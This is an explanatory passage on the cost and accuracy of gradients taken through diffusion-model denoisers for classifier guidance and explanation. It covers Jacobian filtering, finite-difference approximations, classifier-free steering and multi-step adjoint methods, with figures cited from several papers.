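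Memory is often the tighter limit. The backward pass uses each layer's intermediate results, called activations, so they must be kept in memory after the forward pass. Graikos et al. (2024) report that Stable Diffusion needs about 9 GB for forward passes on a single image and about 17 GB with backpropagation. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest, which takes roughly one more forward pass.

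A classifier trained on noisy images avoids the pass back through the denoiser, but it has to be trained. Suppose we fine-tune BEiT on ten million noisy images, about eight passes through ImageNet. A sampler runs the denoiser forward anyway, so each gradient from the new classifier saves one backward pass through the denoiser. These savings would equal the compute used for training after about 9.6 million gradients, or 39,000 images at 250 steps each. Noise training therefore saves compute when generating images in bulk, but explaining a few hundred decisions takes less compute with the denoiser-classifier chain.

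In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) timed several methods on 16 CIFAR-10 images with 100 sampling steps. Guidance from a noise-trained classifier took 6.9 seconds. TFG, a method by Ye and colleagues that combines several ways of guiding with an off-the-shelf classifier, took 101.7 seconds. This version of TFG runs each step four times. Running each step once would take about 25 seconds, nearly four times as long as guidance from the noise-trained classifier. TFG does other work besides backpropagating through the denoiser, so the backward pass explains only part of the difference.

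Averaging the gradient over noise draws means repeating the whole computation for each draw, because every draw gives a different noisy image and therefore a different J. The random error falls only with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many. Certification takes even more compute. It needs only forward passes, but running them on 10,000 noisy copies of each image takes as much compute as 5,000 gradients.

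The random augmentation that Shen and colleagues use takes less computation than averaging over noise. All ten altered copies come from the same denoised image, so we can average their gradients first and then backpropagate through the denoiser once. For the ImageNet pair, this takes about 9 trillion operations, compared with 30 trillion for ten noise draws. The moving average that Vaeth and colleagues use adds almost no computation, since it reuses gradients from earlier sampling steps.

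### Leaving out the Jacobian

Using the classifier's gradient g at the denoised image saves about 38% of the arithmetic and avoids storing the denoiser's activations. It also loses any alignment that J adds, and *DiffAug*'s before-and-after figure suggests that most of the alignment comes from J.

Leaving out J should matter less in a sampler than in a picture of the gradient. If the sampler moves the noisy image a small distance along g, the next denoised image changes by about Jg, so the denoiser still filters the change. This may be why Ma and colleagues got good images although they seem to have left out J. Good samples are therefore no evidence that the gradient itself looks like an image.

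Filtering in the forward pass is not always enough. Graikos and colleagues tested MPGD, a guidance method that leaves out J, on filling in the missing half of an image. The mismatch involves only the known pixels, so g is zero throughout the missing half, and MPGD failed to carry information to distant pixels. A classifier's gradient usually covers the whole image, so the chain may not have this problem.

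Their experiment with face segmentation maps is closer to our case because its guiding network responds to every pixel. The table shows how well 100 generated faces matched the target maps. It also gives the faces' CLIP-FID, a version of FID that uses features from CLIP, a network that relates images to text.

| Method | Overlap with target map (higher is better) | CLIP-FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
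| No guidance | 0.09 | 48.8 |
| MPGD, weaker guidance | 0.36 | 56.4 |
| MPGD, stronger guidance | 0.47 | 77.1 |
| Finite differences, which keep J | 0.42 | 59.8 |

With strong guidance, MPGD matched the maps best but produced visible artifacts. We would expect this if the unfiltered gradient lowers the guiding network's loss partly through unrealistic changes. The methods differ in other ways too, and 100 images is a small sample, so the table is only moderate evidence that J helps.

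### Is the Jacobian nearly diagonal?

In *STRESSDREAM*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) steer video models that predict the results of a robot's or car's actions, looking for plausible failures such as spilled coffee beans. They adjust the initial noise to raise the score a vision-language model gives the finished video for showing the failure. The exact gradient requires backpropagating through 50 denoising steps. They avoid this by replacing the Jacobian of those steps with a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves only the score's gradient with respect to the finished video, multiplied by a constant.

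Multiplying by a constant changes only the gradient's length, so its direction is the same as if the Jacobian were left out. Seo and colleagues, however, justify the constant by citing Ahn and colleagues (2024), who plotted the Jacobian of a Stable Diffusion model at ten timesteps in *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* and found it close to a multiple of the identity except at small timesteps. If that were true of J, the denoiser would not filter the gradient at all.

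But Ahn and colleagues plotted the Jacobian of the predicted noise ε̂, and J is the Jacobian of the denoised image. Since x̂ = x − σε̂,

σ ∂ε̂/∂x = I − J.

At high noise, J is small in most directions, so the right-hand side is close to the identity regardless of J's structure. In the two-variance example with σ = 10, I − J is diag(0.962, 0.9999), but J is diag(0.038, 0.0001), which passes the first component 385 times as strongly as the second.

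The same thing happens with realistic numbers. If we treat *DiffAug*'s singular values for CIFAR-10 as the eigenvalues of a symmetric J, they sum to roughly 150, so J's 3,072 diagonal entries average about 0.05 and those of I − J average about 0.95. The off-diagonal entries have a typical size of about 0.003. A heatmap of I − J would show a bright diagonal on an almost blank background, even though the more than nine million off-diagonal entries together account for about 90% of the squared length when J multiplies random noise.

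The published heatmaps also cover only a 500 × 500 section of the matrix, less than 0.1% of its entries. They stop resembling the identity at small timesteps, where J itself may be closest to the identity.

So the heatmaps don't conflict with the image-like eigenvectors that Graikos and colleagues found in 2026. They computed those from the Jacobian of the denoised image in SiT models, at noise levels from about σ = 0.05 to 19 in the models' compressed representation. Their 2024 maps for Stable Diffusion, a close relative of the model in the heatmaps, show similar structure. Perturbing a single position in one eye or ear often affected the other one too, which would not happen if the Jacobian were diagonal. Seo and colleagues did not measure the Jacobians of their video models, and nobody seems to have tested the nearly diagonal claim on the pixel-based denoisers used in the chain.

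Small deviations from the identity also compound over many steps. If two patterns start equally strong, and one gains 5% per step while the other loses 5%, their strengths differ by a factor of about 150 after 50 steps.

The approximation worked in practice. For Vista, a driving model, the exact gradient could not practically fit on an 80 GB graphics card, even with checkpointing. The approximate gradient steadily raised the score, and 20 updates took about 30 minutes. For Ctrl-World, a smaller robot model, both gradients were feasible, but only the approximate one raised the score. Seo and colleagues suspect that the exact gradient vanished or lost precision over the 50 steps.

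These results don't show that the Jacobian is nearly diagonal, because a small step raises the score whenever it is less than 90° from the true gradient. For a single pass through an exact denoiser, g meets this condition unless the true gradient is zero, however strongly J filters. This guarantee does not extend to a product of 50 Jacobians, but the single-pass case shows that a usable direction can differ greatly from the gradient.

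### Replacing the backward pass with a forward pass

If J is symmetric, then Jᵀg = Jg, and Jg is the change in the denoised image when the noisy image moves along g. We can therefore estimate the chain's gradient from two forward passes:

Jᵀg ≈ (D(x + δg) − D(x))/δ,

where δ is a small step size. We denoise x, run the classifier forward and backward to get g, denoise x + δg, and subtract. The denoiser's activations never need to be stored.

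The finite-difference method comes from the 2024 paper by Graikos and colleagues, who used it to impose constraints on generated images. They derived it differently, starting from the fact that changing the denoised image by a desired amount e requires moving the noisy image by J⁻¹e. Finding J⁻¹e takes too much computation, so they take repeated small steps along Je instead. They did not test the method with an image classifier, so we are inferring from the symmetry of the ideal J that it can be used for the chain.

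For the ImageNet pair, this takes 3.0 trillion operations, the same as ordinary backpropagation, because a forward pass replaces a backward one. It uses less memory, though, and needs about a quarter less arithmetic than checkpointing. Graikos and colleagues report much larger reductions in time. Filling in missing regions took 15 seconds per image, against six to eight minutes for two methods that backpropagate, but those methods also take many more denoising steps. The gap was smaller for matching the style of a reference image, at 45 seconds against 80 for FreeDoM, which backpropagates through the denoiser.

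The step size matters, but not very much. On a test of filling in a large box, δ = 0.005 and δ = 0.05 gave FIDs of 42.0 and 42.4, close to the 44.9 from computing Jg exactly. Steps ten times below and ten times above this range raised the FID to 69.0 and 61.4, respectively. For a classifier, it would make sense to rescale g to a fixed length first and undo the rescaling afterwards, because a near-certain prediction makes g so short that rounding errors could swamp the finite difference.

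The larger problem is that trained Jacobians are not quite symmetric. Graikos and colleagues found that the symmetric part of Stable Diffusion's J has much larger leading eigenvalues than the skew part, so Jg and Jᵀg probably agree best along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. They can still lead to different images. In a test of adding a red square to the middle of a black-and-white grid, five updates with J gave a more coherent picture than five with Jᵀ, and tended to copy the new texture to the grid's other intersections.

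This may be an advantage for generating images, but it calls for caution when explaining a classifier, because Jg may look more like an image than the chain's true gradient does while describing the chain less accurately. Computing both for a few images and reporting the angle between them would show how much the shortcut changes the gradient's direction.

### Steering without a classifier gradient

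If the goal is only to generate images of a class, we may not need a classifier's gradient. Wang and colleagues prepare the guidance in advance from labelled examples, using a different method at high noise than at medium and low noise.

At high noise, the method approximates both the class and the whole dataset by Gaussian distributions, for which the ideal denoiser has a simple formula. It then adds the difference between the two denoised images to the diffusion model's estimate. For Gaussian data, this difference is σ² times the exact class gradient, so the method approximates that gradient rather than the one obtained by differentiating through the denoiser and classifier.

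At medium and low noise, one method records the diffusion model's activations on noisy labelled images, finds a direction that separates the target class from the rest, and adds that direction to the activations during sampling. This takes one extra forward pass per guided step.

On CIFAR-10, a separate classifier recognised the target class in 96.6% of the new method's images, compared with 86.0% for guidance from a noise-trained classifier and 77.1% for TFG. The FIDs were 41.4, 41.9 and 73.9 respectively. The new method took 6.2 seconds to generate 16 images. On four ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 59.8% for TFG, and each image took 7.9 seconds instead of 79.7. The preparation took about 25 minutes, and the time saved on each image made up for this after 22 images.

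Shenoy, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling*, keep an off-the-shelf classifier but never differentiate it. A ResNet-101 labels the denoised image during sampling. If the probability of the desired class is too low, the sampler steers away from the most likely wrong class by adding a multiple of

s(x | desired class) − s(x | wrong class),

where s(x | ·) is a class-conditional score. If both scores are exact, this difference is the exact gradient of the log odds between the two classes. The classifier chooses the wrong class and the strength of the guidance, while the class-conditional diffusion model supplies the direction. A guided step takes two forward passes through diffusion models.

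On 512 × 512 ImageNet images, the method raised the share of images that a classifier assigned to the intended class from 90.0% to 95.4%. It also lowered FD-DINOv2, a distance similar to FID, from 68.3 to 40.7. However, the second score came from a smaller, less trained diffusion model, and steering away from such a model helps even without a classifier. That technique, Autoguidance, reached 90.6% and an FD-DINOv2 of 38.5 on its own. The classifier therefore seems to have improved the match with the class more than the overall image quality.

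Both methods are good alternatives to the chain's gradient for generation, but they cannot replace it as an explanation because neither measures how a classifier's output depends on the pixels.

### Differentiating through several steps

*Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses more computation, estimating the clean image in four or five deterministic denoising steps and differentiating through all of them. The method stores only the intermediate images, whereas ordinary backpropagation would have to store the activations of every step. It then works backward one step at a time, solving an equation for how the gradient changes.

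The running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. For the ImageNet pair, a four-step gradient would take about 10 trillion operations if all the activations fit in memory and 14 trillion with recomputation. That is three to five times as many as the one-step gradient takes.

In return, the guiding network receives a sharper image. On a small style-matching test, the style loss fell from 482.7 with FreeDoM's one-step estimate to 386.6, and the match with the text prompt improved slightly. The gains were smaller for faces guided towards a particular person's identity, where the identity loss fell from 0.602 to 0.574 and FID from 65.2 to 64.3. Using more than four steps brought little further improvement. Pan and colleagues also limit the computation by guiding only some of the sampling steps, such as 40 of 100. They did not test class guidance with an image classifier.

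They argue that more steps bring the estimate closer, on average, to the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This cannot be true in general. With an exact score, the one-step estimate is already the average of those images, and that average minimises the expected squared distance to them. For Gaussian data, it also minimises the expected distance. A likelier benefit is that the multi-step estimate looks more like the sharp photographs the guiding network was trained on.

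More steps can also weaken the filter. For Gaussian data, the one-step denoiser multiplies each component of the gradient by λ, the corresponding eigenvalue of J, while many small deterministic steps multiply it by √λ. In the two-variance example with σ² = 1, these steps turn the gradient (1, 5) into (0.89, 0.50), which is 29° from the data direction instead of 3.5°. A multi-step gradient may therefore look less like an image than the one-step gradient does, even though the classifier receives a more realistic image.
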